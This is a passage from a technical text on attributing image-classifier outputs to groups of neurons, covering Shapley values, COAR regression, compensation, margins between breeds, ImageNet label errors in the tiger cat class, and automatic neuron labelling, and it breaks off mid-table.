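Each term is the change from adding part $i$ to a set that lacks it. The formula averages these changes over all sets of the same size, then over all sizes. We get the same result if we add the parts one at a time in every possible order and average the change when part $i$ is added. In the redundant pair, whichever unit comes first adds 1 and the other adds 0, so each gets 0.5 on average. Each unit in the complementary pair also gets 0.5, because the first adds 0 and the second adds 1.

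Like integrated gradients, Shapley values satisfy completeness. They add up to the difference between the output with all parts present and the output with all parts removed. A part that never changes the output gets zero, and two interchangeable parts get equal values. When two outputs are added, each part's value for the total is the sum of its values for the two outputs. No other way of dividing the credit has all these properties.

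Integrated gradients matches the Shapley values in the table only because the two activations are equal. If the redundant pair has activations of 3 and 1, integrated gradients splits the credit in proportion to them, 0.75 to 0.25. The Shapley values are still 0.5 each, since either unit alone produces the full effect.

The main drawback is the amount of computation, because a network with $n$ parts has $2^n$ subsets and each requires its own run. For the six NMF groups in the dog-and-cat photograph, only 64 runs of the later layers would give exact Shapley values for all 1,000 logits and every interaction among the groups. For the filters of a whole network, the number of subsets has thousands of digits, so researchers have to sample.

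### Neuron Shapley

In *Neuron Shapley*, Ghorbani and Zou (2020) estimated Shapley values for 17,216 filters of Inception-v3, a successor to GoogLeNet. They used the network's accuracy on ImageNet images as the output $V$. They removed a filter by fixing its output at its average over a set of validation images.

The method puts all the filters in a random order, removes them one at a time and records how much accuracy falls at each step. A filter's average fall over many random orders estimates its Shapley value. Two shortcuts reduce the work, each by a factor of about ten:

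- Once accuracy drops below a threshold, the method stops and counts the filters that remain in that order as contributing nothing.
- It keeps a confidence interval for each filter and spends further samples only on filters that might or might not belong in the top 100. Choosing samples this way is an example of a multi-armed bandit algorithm.

When Ghorbani and Zou removed the ten filters with the highest values, accuracy fell from 74% to 38%. It fell to 8% when they removed 20 and to chance when they removed 30. Removing 20 random filters made no difference. When they ranked the filters by conductance instead, they had to remove twice as many to reduce accuracy to chance.

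Another search, for filters that matter for one class, excluded the 20% of filters that mattered most for overall accuracy. For the class "carousel", removing the top 10 remaining filters by Shapley value cut accuracy to 20%, and removing the top 20 cut it to 8%. When filters were ranked by conductance instead, the same removals cut accuracy to 64% and 40%. One of the critical filters for "zebra" responded to diagonal stripes, and one for "dumbbell" responded to people with visible arms, who often appear in photographs of dumbbells.

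When filters are removed in random order, half of the removals happen in networks that have already lost more than half of their filters. Accuracy is close to zero by then, so these removals hardly affect Shapley estimates for accuracy, which mainly reflect less damaged networks. A logit has no lower limit and can keep rising and falling after the network has stopped recognising anything, so Shapley values for a beagle logit would include many changes with little relevance to the intact network. This matters less when removing a few groups in one layer, although removing all six NMF groups would also give the later layers a very unusual input.

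### COAR: predicting the effect of many removals

Shapley values divide up a total, but they don't directly predict what happens when a researcher removes a particular set of filters. *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation* (Shah, Ilyas and Mądry, 2024) presents a method for making such predictions, called COAR (component attribution via regression).

They applied it to a ResNet-50 with 22,720 filters. For one ImageNet photograph, the method works as follows:

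1. Choose a random 5% of the filters, which is 1,136 of them, and set their weights to zero.
2. Run the photograph through the damaged network and record the correct-class margin, which is the logit of the correct class minus the highest logit of any other class.
3. Repeat this 100,000 times with new random subsets.
4. Fit a linear regression that predicts the margin from the list of intact filters.

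The regression has the form

$$\text{margin} \approx b + \sum_{i=1}^{22{,}720} w_i x_i$$

where $x_i$ is 1 if filter $i$ is intact and 0 if the run removed it. The fitting chooses $b$ and the weights $w_i$ to minimise the total squared error over the runs. Each weight is a signed contribution to the margin, and the predicted effect of removing a group is the sum of its members' weights.

Shah and colleagues removed new random subsets of filters and compared the actual margins with the predicted ones. The correlation averaged 0.65 over the test images. It fell to 0.34 when they instead weighted each filter by the effect of removing it alone. Squaring these correlations suggests that the two methods account for roughly 42% and 12% of the variation. Conductance and a similar method based on integrated gradients did even worse.

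Part of COAR's advantage comes from the test removing random subsets of filters, as COAR's fitting does. Removing a single filter measures its effect in an otherwise intact network, while COAR measures its average effect in networks that have also lost about 1,100 others. COAR still did better than the alternatives when the test removed a larger or smaller share of the filters. In a smaller network for CIFAR-10, where the fitting removed 10% of the filters, the correlation fell only from 0.74 to 0.68 when the test removed 15%.

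#### Removing eight filters

Shah and colleagues also used the weights to choose filters to remove. To remove the ResNet-50's ability to recognize the class "chain-link fence", they computed weights for ten images of such fences and 50 random images, then looked for filters whose weights were reliably higher for the fences. Removing eight of these filters cut accuracy on the class from 66% to 20%, with no noticeable effect on other classes. Removing 15 filters had a similar effect for each of three other classes: folding chair, military uniform and revolver.

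The method can also correct single mistakes. Removing three filters changed the network's answer for one photograph from "keyboard" to the correct "ballpoint pen". These experiments show that removing filters with large weights together has a strong effect, but not that the size of this effect equals the sum of the weights.

For a photograph of a Labrador, the correct-class margin may compare Labrador with beagle in one run and with golden retriever in the next, because the strongest competitor can change. A filter's regression weight therefore does not show which other class the filter helps the network rule out. Researchers can fit the regression to another output instead. Shah and colleagues used the logit for an enlarged heart in a chest X-ray network, and the correlation was 0.7.

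#### What a linear model can miss

A linear model has no interaction terms. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that the true relationship is highly nonlinear, but cite the correlations as evidence that the approximation still works. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a review, also notes that COAR leaves out the complexity of the relationships between components.

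Because the units in each of the two earlier pairs interact, the regression weight of unit $a$ depends on how often $b$ is removed. Suppose each run removes each unit independently with probability $p$. In the redundant pair, $a$ makes a difference only when $b$ is missing, so its weight is $p$. In the complementary pair, $a$ makes a difference only when $b$ is intact, so its weight is $1 - p$.

| Share removed in each run | Weight of each redundant unit | Weight of each complementary unit |
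|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0.25 |

When the share removed is 5%, the predicted effect of removing both units is 0.10 for the redundant pair and 1.90 for the complementary pair, but the actual effect is 1 for both pairs. The weights also depend heavily on this share, so a unit can look unimportant in one study and important in another.

*Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) later applied the same kind of regression to models that take in both pictures and text. It measured the effects of attention heads, which move information between positions in the input. For each sample, it used 10,000 runs, each with 75% of the heads removed, and the regression included a penalty that keeps the weights small. At 75%, redundant units get larger weights than complementary ones, the reverse of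 the order at 5%.

Random removals also provide little information about groups of similar filters. If each run removes 5% of the filters, a given pair is removed together in about 250 of 100,000 runs. For a given set of five filters, the expected number of runs that remove all five is 0.03. If a network had five interchangeable floppy-ear filters, COAR's runs would almost certainly never remove all of them together, and a test on random subsets would not reveal the difference between their joint effect and the sum of their individual effects. Methods such as NMF group channels with similar activity, so their groups are more likely than random subsets to contain redundant channels.

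Adding a term to the regression for every pair of filters would require about 258 million more weights, far too many to estimate from 100,000 runs. Shah and colleagues suggest decision trees and kernel methods as possible nonlinear replacements for the regression. With only a few groups, a researcher can measure all the joint effects directly.

#### The cost of 100,000 runs

COAR needs 100,000 runs for each photograph, compared with two passes for activation times gradient and 22,720 runs for removing every filter once. However, Shah and colleagues found that even with a fifth as many runs (20,000, slightly fewer than single removals require), COAR predicted the effects of joint removals better than single removals did. A researcher who stores all the logits from each run can also fit weights for many pairs of classes without running the network again.

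### Backups and compensation

A residual network such as ResNet-50 has a built-in reason to tolerate the loss of a part. Each block adds its output to its input instead of replacing it. With two blocks $f_1$ and $f_2$, and leaving out the ReLU that ResNet-50 applies after each addition, an input $x$ becomes

$$x + f_1(x) + f_2\big(x + f_1(x)\big)$$

Removing the first block leaves $x + f_2(x)$, so the second block still receives $x$ and can still compute much of what it did before. Kousar and Zia cite earlier research that describes such networks as behaving like collections of shallower paths, so removing one block disables only some of the paths.

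GoogLeNet does not add a module's input to its output, so no path bypasses a whole module. Only channels that detect similar features, such as its several floppy-ear detectors, can compensate for a removed channel. Removing one channel may also increase the activity of another. The network's detectors for left-facing and right-facing dog heads suppress each other, so removing one set could increase the other's activity, which would offset part of the loss.

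Several experiments have found signs of redundancy in image classifiers. Amjad and colleagues removed neurons cumulatively because removing one at a time often had a negligible effect. They also describe another team's experiment on a small network for handwritten digits, where removing two neurons together often did more damage than the two single removals combined.

In the smallest MambaVision network, Kousar and Zia tested all 66 pairs of blocks and found a significant interaction in nine. In all nine, both blocks were of the same type, and removing them together did more damage than the two separate removals combined. Most of these pairs were direct neighbours. The researchers also ran their shuffled control on the four strongest pairs. When both blocks shared one shuffle, the disturbances compounded almost as much as the real removals in three of the four. A positive interaction can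 therefore arise because two disturbances push the network in the same direction, even if neither part is a backup for the other.

#### Compensation in language models

Researchers have studied compensation most closely in language models, where they call it self-repair. When they remove one component, later components change their output and partly restore the result. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that these later components counteract the first one all the time and stop when it is removed, rather than switching on in response to damage.

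Suppose a snout group adds 2 to the beagle logit directly, and a later unit that responds to the group subtracts 0.5. Removing the group ends both effects, so the logit falls by only 1.5. This is the correct total effect, but it understates the group's direct contribution. The group and the later unit also have an interaction of +0.5, even though the example is entirely linear, because the unit receives input from the group.

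Ahmad and colleagues tested their explanation on four language models that judged statements as true or false. They reduced the main component's signal in steps instead of removing it all at once. In 68 of 81 later components, the response was roughly proportional to the change in the signal, whereas components that switched on only after serious damage would have started responding suddenly. Of these 68, 52 opposed the main component and 16 reinforced it. The researchers had selected components that promote or suppress words for truth and falsity, so the proportions may differ in the rest of the network. Nobody has shown that the same explanation holds for image classifiers.

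*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) offers a way to find backups. It removes the main components first, measures the effect of removing each remaining one, and compares this with the same measurement in the intact network. For a logit, the difference between the two measurements is exactly the interaction defined above:

$$\big[E_k(A \cup B) - E_k(A)\big] - E_k(B) = I_k(A,B)$$

The term in square brackets is the effect of removing $B$ after removing $A$. In a test on a language model with known backup components, the method ranked a backup above another component 94% of the time. The best gradient-based method that used only the intact network did so 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Measuring effects only after removing the main components gave about 76%, so much of the improvement came from comparing effects before and after that removal. The test covered only one model and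 one task.

#### Small effects and unused groups

Ablating a group may have little effect because other units can do the same job or because a later unit offsets the group's contribution. The effect may also be small only on the images tested. In *Under the Hood of Neural Networks*, Meyes, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues (2020) studied small classifiers for digits, Japanese characters and clothing, and found that removing a modest share of a layer's units barely changed accuracy. They conclude that neither a unit's activity, nor its selectivity, nor the effect of removing it is enough by itself to show its importance.

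In the digit network, removing a random half of the units in one layer at a time reduced accuracy most for class 7 and least for class 3, although the two classes were equally easy to separate in the original images. The network might use more units for class 7, or it might have more backup units for class 3. The accuracy losses alone do not show which explanation is right.

To support the claim that a network does not use a floppy-ear group, a researcher would need to remove the group together with the other floppy-ear channels and repeat the test on many photographs of floppy-eared dogs. If removing the group alone has no effect on the beagle logit, removing the other channels alone lowers it by 1.0, and removing both lowers it by 2.5, then the group contributes 1.5 points as a backup when the other channels are missing.

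## Logits, probabilities and margins between breeds

If removing a group of floppy-ear neurons lowers the beagle logit by 1.5, the network may have lost evidence for only beagles, for floppy-eared dogs, or for all dogs. A researcher cannot tell which from the beagle logit alone. The choice of output to measure matters because the same removal can have a large effect on one output and none on another.

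Suppose a classifier has only four classes, with logits of 8 for Labrador retriever, 7 for beagle, 3 for tiger cat and 1 for lynx. Removing a group of neurons lowers both dog logits by 2 and leaves the cat logits unchanged. Labrador's probability falls only from 0.727 to 0.702, and its lead over beagle is still 1 because the group raised both dog logits equally.

The table compares this group with two others. Each row gives the outputs after the removal.

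| Group removed | Labrador logit | Labrador probability | Labrador minus beagle | Dogs against the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 0.727 | 1 | 5.19 |
| One that raises both dog logits by 2 | 6 | 0.702 | 1 | 3.19 |
| One that raises only the Labrador logit by 2 | 6 | 0.265 | −1 | 4.19 |
| One that lowers only the tiger cat logit by 2 | 8 | 0.705 | 1 | 3.30 |

The Labrador logit falls by 2 in both the second and third rows, but the network's prediction changes to beagle only in the third. Removing the last group leaves the Labrador logit unchanged but changes the Labrador probability almost as much as removing the general dog group does.

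### What each output measures

A single logit includes all the evidence that a class shares with its competitors, such as evidence for dogs in general. It can also include an amount common to all the logits, which has no effect on the softmax probabilities.

The probability takes the competitors into account. If $g_{k,i}$ is the gradient of logit $k$ for unit $i$, the gradient of the probability is

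$$\frac{\partial p_k}{\partial a_i} = p_k \sum_{j \ne k} p_j\,\big(g_{k,i} - g_{j,i}\big)$$

This is a weighted sum of comparisons between class $k$ and each other class, with more weight on the more probable classes. *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes"* (2025) makes the same point and adds that computing gradients from the probability was already common practice. In the four-class example, beagle gets 98% of the weight when $k$ is Labrador, so the Labrador probability mostly reflects the comparison with beagle.

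A drawback of measuring a group's effect as a change in probability is that the change depends on how confident the network already was. In the example, removing the Labrador-only group lowers the Labrador logit by 2 points and the Labrador probability from 0.727 to 0.265. If the logit had started at 15 instead of 8, the same loss would have lowered the probability only from 0.9997 to 0.9975.

The margin between two classes, $M_{t,f} = z_t - z_f$, is the logit of the target $t$, the class to explain, minus the logit of the foil $f$, the class to compare it with. Evidence that raises both logits equally cancels out. A result applies only to that pair, so a group of neurons that does not change the margin between Labrador and beagle may greatly change the margin between Labrador and Siberian husky.

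ImageNet has no single dog class, so measuring support for dogs in general requires a superclass score. If $D$ is the set of dog classes, the margin of dogs against the rest is

$$M_{D,\text{rest}} = \log \sum_{k \in D} e^{z_k} \;-\; \log \sum_{k \notin D} e^{z_k}$$

Each term is a log-sum-exp, so it is at least as large as the largest logit in its set. In the example, the terms are 8.31 and 3.13. Their difference, 5.19 when computed from the unrounded values, is the logarithm of the total dog probability divided by the total probability of all other classes.

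To first order, a group's contribution to the log-sum-exp over a set of classes is a weighted average of its contributions to their logits. Each class's weight is its share of the set's total probability. In the example, Labrador has 73% of the weight among the dogs and beagle has 27%. Breeds with negligible probability barely affect the result, so a researcher who wants every breed to count equally can average the dog logits instead.

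The margin also depends on the number of classes in each group. If the 118 domestic dog logits and the five domestic cat logits were all equal, the margin of dogs against cats would be log(118/5), or about 3.2. A positive margin is therefore not always evidence for a dog, but changes in the margin are still informative.

Some methods use the predicted class as the output. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) defines a contrastive explanation as a minimal set of features that, when changed, changes the prediction. The general dog group is not a contrastive explanation by this definition, because the network still predicts Labrador without it. The predicted class is easy to understand, but it does not reflect a loss of evidence too small to change the prediction.

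### Comparing one class with all the others

A researcher may want to know what favours Labrador without choosing a single class to compare it with. *DiffGradCAM* (Piland, Sweet and Czajka, 2025) tests three summaries of the other logits that can be subtracted from the target logit: their mean, their maximum and their log-sum-exp. The paper applies each difference to Grad-CAM, a widely used method that highlights the image regions that support a class, and compares the resulting heat maps with the ordinary single-logit ones on 5,000 ImageNet images and four classifiers.

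Subtracting the mean left the heat maps almost unchanged. With the maps scaled from 0 to 1, the average squared difference was below 0.001 in every network. Subtracting the maximum or the log-sum-exp changed the maps more, with differences of 0.031 to 0.094 for the maximum and 0.006 to 0.085 for the log-sum-exp.

A likely reason is that softmax training does not push the average of the 1,000 logits up or down, since the probabilities do not depend on it. The average may therefore respond only weakly to what is in the image, and subtracting it changes little.

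Piland and colleagues consider the close match an advantage, because the mean version can replace Grad-CAM without changing its usual results. The mean version is also harder to manipulate in some networks. When they fine-tuned the classifiers to produce misleading Grad-CAM maps, the ordinary maps for ResNet-50 changed by 0.232 on average and the mean version by 0.057. In ConvNeXt, another of the four classifiers, the mean version changed slightly more than the ordinary maps (0.115 compared with 0.111).

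The mean, however, is a poor choice for comparing breeds. If removing a general dog group lowers all 118 domestic dog logits by 2 and no others, the mean of Labrador's 999 competitors falls by only 0.23. Labrador's lead over that mean falls by 1.77, so the group appears to support Labradors in particular. The maximum and the log-sum-exp avoid this error when Labrador's strongest competitors are other dogs.

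### Contrastive concept importance

In *Contrastive Concept Importance*, Visser, Roberts and Hammer (2026) measured how groups of channels contribute to the margin between two classes. They used a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and formed ten groups per class with NMF, following CRAFT. They call these groups concepts and show example image crops for some of them.

For a new image, the method finds the amount $u_i$ of each of the target class's ten groups and rebuilds the layer's activations from them. Let $\hat M_{t,f}(u)$ be the margin that the rest of the network computes from the rebuilt activations. The score of group $i$ is its integrated gradient, with a baseline of zero for all ten amounts:

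$$\mathrm{CCI}_i = u_i \int_0^1 \frac{\partial \hat M_{t,f}(\alpha u)}{\partial u_i}\, d\alpha$$

A group has a positive score if it favours the target and a negative score if it favours the foil. Visser and colleagues chose integrated gradients over CRAFT's Sobol indices because Sobol indices have no sign.

They worked in the network's penultimate layer, where only a weighted sum separates the activations from the logits. The formula then simplifies to

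$$\mathrm{CCI}_i = u_i\,(w_t - w_f)\cdot h_i$$

where $h_i$ is the group's mixture of channels, and $w_t$ and $w_f$ are the final layer's weights for the two classes. Because $u_i$ is never negative, each group also favours the same class in every image where it is present, and only the strength of its effect varies. In an earlier layer the sign could change from image to image.

#### Beagles, foxhounds and ridgebacks

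Each score splits into an effect on the target logit, $P_i$, and an effect from the foil logit, $Q_i$:

$$\mathrm{CCI}_i = P_i + Q_i$$

$Q_i$ is positive when the group lowers the foil logit. Suppose one group adds 3 to the beagle logit and 2.5 to the English foxhound logit. It has $P = 3$ and $Q = -2.5$, so its score is only 0.5, because most of its evidence applies to both breeds. Another group that adds 1 to the beagle logit and subtracts 1 from the foxhound logit has a score of 2, although its effect on the beagle logit is smaller.

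Visser and colleagues chose beagle and English foxhound because the network often confuses them. Several of the beagle groups had large effects on both logits, which partly cancelled out in the margin. Group 9 was important for beagle overall but mattered much less for separating it from foxhound. Group 2 had a strongly negative score, so it favoured foxhound even though the method had found it in beagle images. A reader of an ordinary importance ranking might have counted it as evidence for beagle.

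The network confuses beagles with Rhodesian ridgebacks less often than with foxhounds. Several of the same ten groups raised the beagle logit while raising the ridgeback logit only slightly or lowering it. More groups therefore helped to separate beagle from ridgeback than beagle from foxhound, and group 9 favoured beagle more clearly. Visser and colleagues suggest that the network may confuse beagles with foxhounds partly because so few groups separate them.

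This explanation is plausible, but the ten groups come only from the beagle class. They may miss features that the network uses to recognise foxhounds, which could also separate the breeds. Visser and colleagues propose testing groups shared by many classes in future work.

#### Deleting groups for 202 pairs

To check the scores, Visser and colleagues deleted groups in order of importance and measured the margin. In one version, they set the deleted groups' amounts to zero and rebuilt the activations from the remaining groups. In the other, they started from the network's real activations and projected out the deleted groups' channel mixtures.

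The first check is weak in this layer because the margin is linear, so deleting a group from the rebuilt activations must change the rebuilt margin by exactly that group's score. The second check is more informative because the real activations also include what the ten groups do not reproduce.

For beagle and foxhound, following the signed rankings moved the margin in the expected directions in both tests. The deletion curves reversed partway through, as deletion moved from groups that favour one breed to groups that favour the other.

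Visser and colleagues then repeated the second test on 202 class pairs, deleting two groups each time. Deleting groups chosen by the contrastive ranking changed the margin in the expected direction more than deleting groups chosen by a random ranking. The contrastive ranking also did better than ordinary class importance, especially for groups that favoured the foil, probably because the ordinary ranking is not designed to find groups that work against the target.

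The size of the scores is less reliable because NMF reproduces the activations imperfectly. If the real margin is 1.0 but the margin from the rebuilt activations is 1.6, the scores account for 1.6. The deletion tests support using the scores to rank groups and tell which class they favour, but a group with a score of 0.8 may not contribute 0.8 points to the real margin.

#### Breed evidence and dog evidence

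A further experiment tested whether the groups that separate two classes also affect broader categories. For each pair, Visser and colleagues intervened on the two groups with the highest contrastive ranking. They compared the change in the pair's margin with the change in a superclass margin, such as dogs against the rest:

$$\text{specificity} = \frac{|\Delta M_{t,f}|}{|\Delta M_{t,f}| + |\Delta M_{G,\text{rest}}| + \epsilon}$$

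Here $G$ is the broader category, and $\epsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. In the four-class example, the group that raises both dog logits has a specificity of 0 for Labrador against beagle. The group that raises only the Labrador logit has a specificity of 2/(2 + 1), or about 0.67.

When beagles were compared with foxhounds, specificity was low if the broader category was dogs or carnivores, so the groups that best separated the two breeds also provided much of the evidence for dogs in general. Specificity tended to rise with broader categories, such as organisms, and with foils less closely related to beagles. The same trend appeared in tests with 12 target classes from different parts of ImageNet.

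The choice of foil explains part of the trend. General dog evidence cancels out in the margin between beagle and foxhound, but it contributes fully to the margin between beagle and a vehicle. High specificity measured against a distant foil therefore does not show that a group responds to a trait particular to beagles.

### Alaskan malamutes, huskies and people

Contrastive concept importance keeps the target class's groups and changes only the output. *Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting* (Herdt and Otero Baguer, 2025) instead forms new groups for each comparison. One example compares the Alaskan malamute with the Siberian husky, two similar-looking breeds, in a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial attacks (small image changes meant to fool a network).

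The researchers first explained each breed separately, using six NMF groups that supported it. The two sets of groups looked almost the same, mostly showing noses, eyes, ears and fur. As a check, the researchers combined one example crop from each malamute group into a single image. The network gave this image a probability of 0.37 for Eskimo dog, 0.16 for husky and only 0.14 for malamute, so the groups seemed to describe a generic dog.

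For the contrast, Herdt and Otero Baguer took these steps:

1. They collected activations from image positions that strongly supported the network's malamute or husky prediction.
2. They trained a linear classifier to tell the two sets of activations apart.
3. They kept only the positions on the malamute side of the boundary, and gave more weight to those farther from it.
4. They applied NMF to the weighted activations to get six new groups, then repeated the last two steps for husky.

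Only one of the new malamute groups showed a dog's head. Three others showed feet on grass, grass alone and the tops of human heads. An image made from the new crops had a malamute probability of 0.50. Most of the husky groups still showed parts of the head.

People and grass had not appeared among the groups for malamute alone, and neither helps identify a dog's breed. Herdt and Otero Baguer therefore suspected that the network was biased, and tested the human heads directly by pasting a person into the lower right corner of 60 images that the network had classified as husky. They also tried a black patch, to account for the part of the image that the person covered.

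| Version of the 60 images | Average husky probability | Average malamute probability |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.377 | 0.203 |
| With a black patch | 0.342 | 0.189 |
| With a person | 0.265 | 0.265 |

Compared with the black patch, the pasted person lowered the husky probability by 0.077 and raised the malamute probability by 0.076. This is good evidence that the shift towards malamute came mainly from the pasted image rather than from covering part of the picture. But the person came from a photograph that the network had classified as malamute, so the pasted image may have included other features that favour that breed. Repeating the test with people from husky photographs would help rule this out. The researchers did not test grass, so its effect remains a hypothesis.

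The linear classifiers were also tested on other pairs of classes by moving an image's activations towards a different class. In the adversarially trained network, this raised the average probability of the new class from 0.001 to 0.637. In an ordinary ResNet-50 it rose only to 0.335, so the boundaries may be less reliable in that network. Most of these pairs were random, and random pairs are usually much easier to tell apart than malamutes and huskies.

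### What "tiger cat" measures

A margin is only useful if both classes have a clear meaning. The 2018 analysis of the puppy and kitten used tiger cat as its cat class, but the images with that label show several kinds of animal.

Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2024), in *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset*, trace the problem to how ImageNet got its labels. Its classes come from WordNet, a database of English words and their meanings. Software collected candidate images from the web, and paid workers checked whether each image showed the named object, without seeing alternative labels.

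WordNet defines a tiger cat as a cat with a striped coat and a tabby as a cat with a grey or tawny coat "mottled with black". Many pet cats fit both definitions. "Tiger cat" is also a name for small wild cats of Central and South America, which WordNet lists as a separate meaning. Some photographs of these wild cats ended up in the tiger cat class, along with many photographs of tigers.

Kisel and colleagues estimated the proportions by classifying the training images of three classes with OpenCLIP, a model that matches images with written descriptions.

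| OpenCLIP's answer | Images labelled tabby | Images labelled tiger cat | Images labelled tiger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabby | 76.4% | 57.2% | 0.1% |
| Tiger cat | 8.5% | 6.9% | 0% |
| Tiger | 0% | 23.8% | 99.2% |
| Another class | 15.1% | 12.1% | 0.7% |

These figures come from a model's classifications, not a hand count. The 57.2% does not mean that more than half of the tiger cat labels are wrong, because many of those cats fit either name. The 23.8% estimate of mislabelled tigers is more reliable because OpenCLIP recognised nearly all the images in the tiger class and mistook no tabbies for tigers. *Adversarial TCAV* (2020) reports a similar proportion in the validation set, with 12 tigers among the 50 images of the tiger cat class.

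This is a high error rate even for ImageNet. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) relabelled all 50,000 validation images and found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong. Tigers alone make up twice that share of the tiger cat class. The new labels cover only the validation images, so they do not change what existing networks learned from the training set.

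Other cat classes also have faults. *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary* (2023) reports that the lynx class includes Blue Lynx Ragdolls, which are domestic cats. If a group of neurons responds to a pet cat's face and raises the lynx logit, these images could explain why.

Networks can still separate the animals within the tiger cat class. *ChannelExplorer* (2025) examined the activations of 50 tiger cat images and found two clusters in the late layers, one of which contained tigers. Some channels were active for only one cluster. The network therefore detects tiger features, and the problem is in how it learned to use them.

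The network may have learned to give tigers some tiger cat probability, and a rough calculation shows how much. If the tiger and tiger cat classes each have 1,300 training images and 23.8% of the tiger cat images show tigers, about 310 tigers have the wrong label and 1,300 have the right one. A network that could not tell these two sets of photographs apart would do best in training by giving any tiger a tiger cat probability of about 19%. Tiger stripes would then favour tiger over tiger cat, and tiger cat over classes such as beagle or teapot.

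### Stripes that count against tiger cat

Huang, Mishra and colleagues (2022) came across the same class in *ConceptExplainer* while demonstrating software for exploring what a network has learned. They used GoogLeNet's layer 4c. For each class, the software cuts sample images into patches and groups the patches into ten concepts by their activations. For each concept, it then trains a linear classifier to find a direction in the layer that separates that concept's patches from other patches.

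A concept's TCAV score is the share of a class's images for which a small step in the concept's direction would raise the class's output. Huang and colleagues call a concept positive if its score is above 0.5 and negative if it is below.

Most of the concepts for tiger cat had negative scores, and many looked like random patches. The most negative one showed tiger stripes. GoogLeNet also classified 11 images labeled tiger cat as tigers, and all 11 appeared to show real tigers. In a study of ten people who were not deep learning experts, a couple noticed the wrong labels without prompting.

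Huang and colleagues suggest that the stripes did not count in favour of tiger cat because the tigers in the mislabelled images were often too small for their stripes to be detected easily. This might explain a weak effect, but not why the stripes had the most negative score of all. The correctly labelled tigers offer a more direct explanation. They outnumber the mislabelled ones by about four to one, so training on them could teach the network to treat tiger stripes as evidence against tiger cat.

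The score also doesn't measure the size of the effect. Suppose a step towards stripes raises the tiger cat logit by 5 in 40 images and lowers it by 0.1 in the other 60. The score is 0.4, which counts as negative, although the average effect is an increase of 1.94.

Even a clearly negative effect on the tiger cat logit would not show that stripes make the network less likely to classify an image as a cat. For example, a stripe group might raise the tiger logit by 2, lower the tiger cat logit by 0.5 and lower the beagle logit by 3. This would favour tiger over tiger cat, and tiger cat over beagle, by 2.5 points each.

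A researcher could test the effect of the stripes by removing the group of neurons and measuring the margins of tiger cat against tiger, tabby and beagle. It would be best to do this separately for photographs of pet cats and of tigers, because the images labelled tiger cat include both and an average would mix them. Combining the tabby and tiger cat logits with a log-sum-exp would also avoid treating two names for similar pets as competitors, but the mislabelled tigers would still have affected the network's training.

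## When a contribution shows where a concept is

Suppose that removing a group of units lowers the Labrador retriever logit by 1.5, and that the group is most active where a photograph shows floppy ears. A researcher might conclude that this group is where the network represents floppy ears. That conclusion rests on five premises:

- The group responds to floppy ears and to little else.
- Its effect on the logit comes from that response.
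- The effect is strongest for breeds with floppy ears.
- The response and the effect recur across photographs.
- No other group carries the same information.

Weaker claims need fewer premises. The table separates three claims that are easy to confuse.

| Claim about the group | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| It contributes to the Labrador logit | A measured effect on stated photographs, relative to a stated baseline |
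| It represents floppy ears | Also a selective response to floppy ears, and an effect that depends on the ears, favours floppy-eared breeds and recurs on new photographs |
| It is the only place for floppy ears | Also evidence that no other units carry the information |

Google's article on the dog-and-cat photograph says that a floppy-ear detector helped the network classify an image as a Labrador retriever. This claims both that the detector contributed to the classification and that it represents floppy ears. The article acknowledges that its diagrams depend on neurons having a fairly consistent meaning across images and on pictures that show this meaning accurately.

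### Naming what a group responds to

Researchers usually name a group by finding images that activate it strongly and looking for what the images have in common. They can generate these images from noise, a method called feature visualisation, or search a dataset for the photographs or parts of photographs that activate the group most.

Generated images can separate things that occur together in photographs. A photograph of a floppy ear nearly always shows a dog's head and fur as well, so it cannot show which of them activates the group. But optimisation usually produces a single extreme example, and *Feature Visualization* warns that even a genuine example may show only one facet of a feature. For instance, a dog classifier should recognise both close-ups of dogs' faces and wider profile views, which look quite different. Adding a term that rewards variety to the optimisation can reveal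 more facets.

*Don't trust your eyes* (2023) found that networks process generated images differently from natural ones. If a unit responds to cats, a good generated image for it should activate much the same earlier units as real cat photographs do. A generated image shows something that can activate a unit, but photographs may activate that unit through different earlier units. Names based on generated images therefore need to be checked against photographs.

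Looking at pictures for thousands of units takes a long time, so several methods assign names automatically. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, used a version of CLIP, a model that turns both images and texts into lists of numbers that researchers can compare. For each unit, SemanticLens takes a few dozen of the images that activate it most, crops them to the relevant part and averages their CLIP lists into one list $\vartheta$. It then scores every candidate label:

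$$\text{score} = \cos(\vartheta_{\text{label}}, \vartheta) - \cos(\vartheta_{\text{empty}}, \vartheta)$$

Here cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point in the same direction, and $\vartheta_{\text{empty}}$ comes from a text template without a label. The unit gets the label with the highest score, or no label if every score is below 0.025.

Dreyer and colleagues applied this to a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. In its last layer of 2,048 units, "dog" was the most common label, with over 146 units, or about 7%. The next most common were "insect" with 34, "food" with 32 and "bird" with 31. ImageNet's many dog classes probably explain the difference.

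The candidate labels for this experiment included "dog", "ear" and "snout" but not "floppy ear", so a unit that responded only to floppy ears would have received a broader label or none. The count therefore shows that many units respond to dogs, but not which of them respond to a dog's ears, its coat or a single breed.

### Testing the labels

A label is only useful if another sample of images would give the same one. In *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025) used the bootstrap to test whether labels stayed the same. They made 100 new sets of images, each the same size as the original set and drawn from it at random with repeats allowed, and labelled the units again on each one.

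Two labelling methods were tested. Network Dissection compares where a unit is active with hand-drawn outlines of objects, parts and textures. CLIP-Dissect uses CLIP to estimate how well each image matches each label, then picks the label whose estimates best fit the unit's activations. The table shows how often a unit's most frequent label ranked first, averaged over units.

| Network | CLIP-Dissect | Network Dissection |
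|---|---|---|
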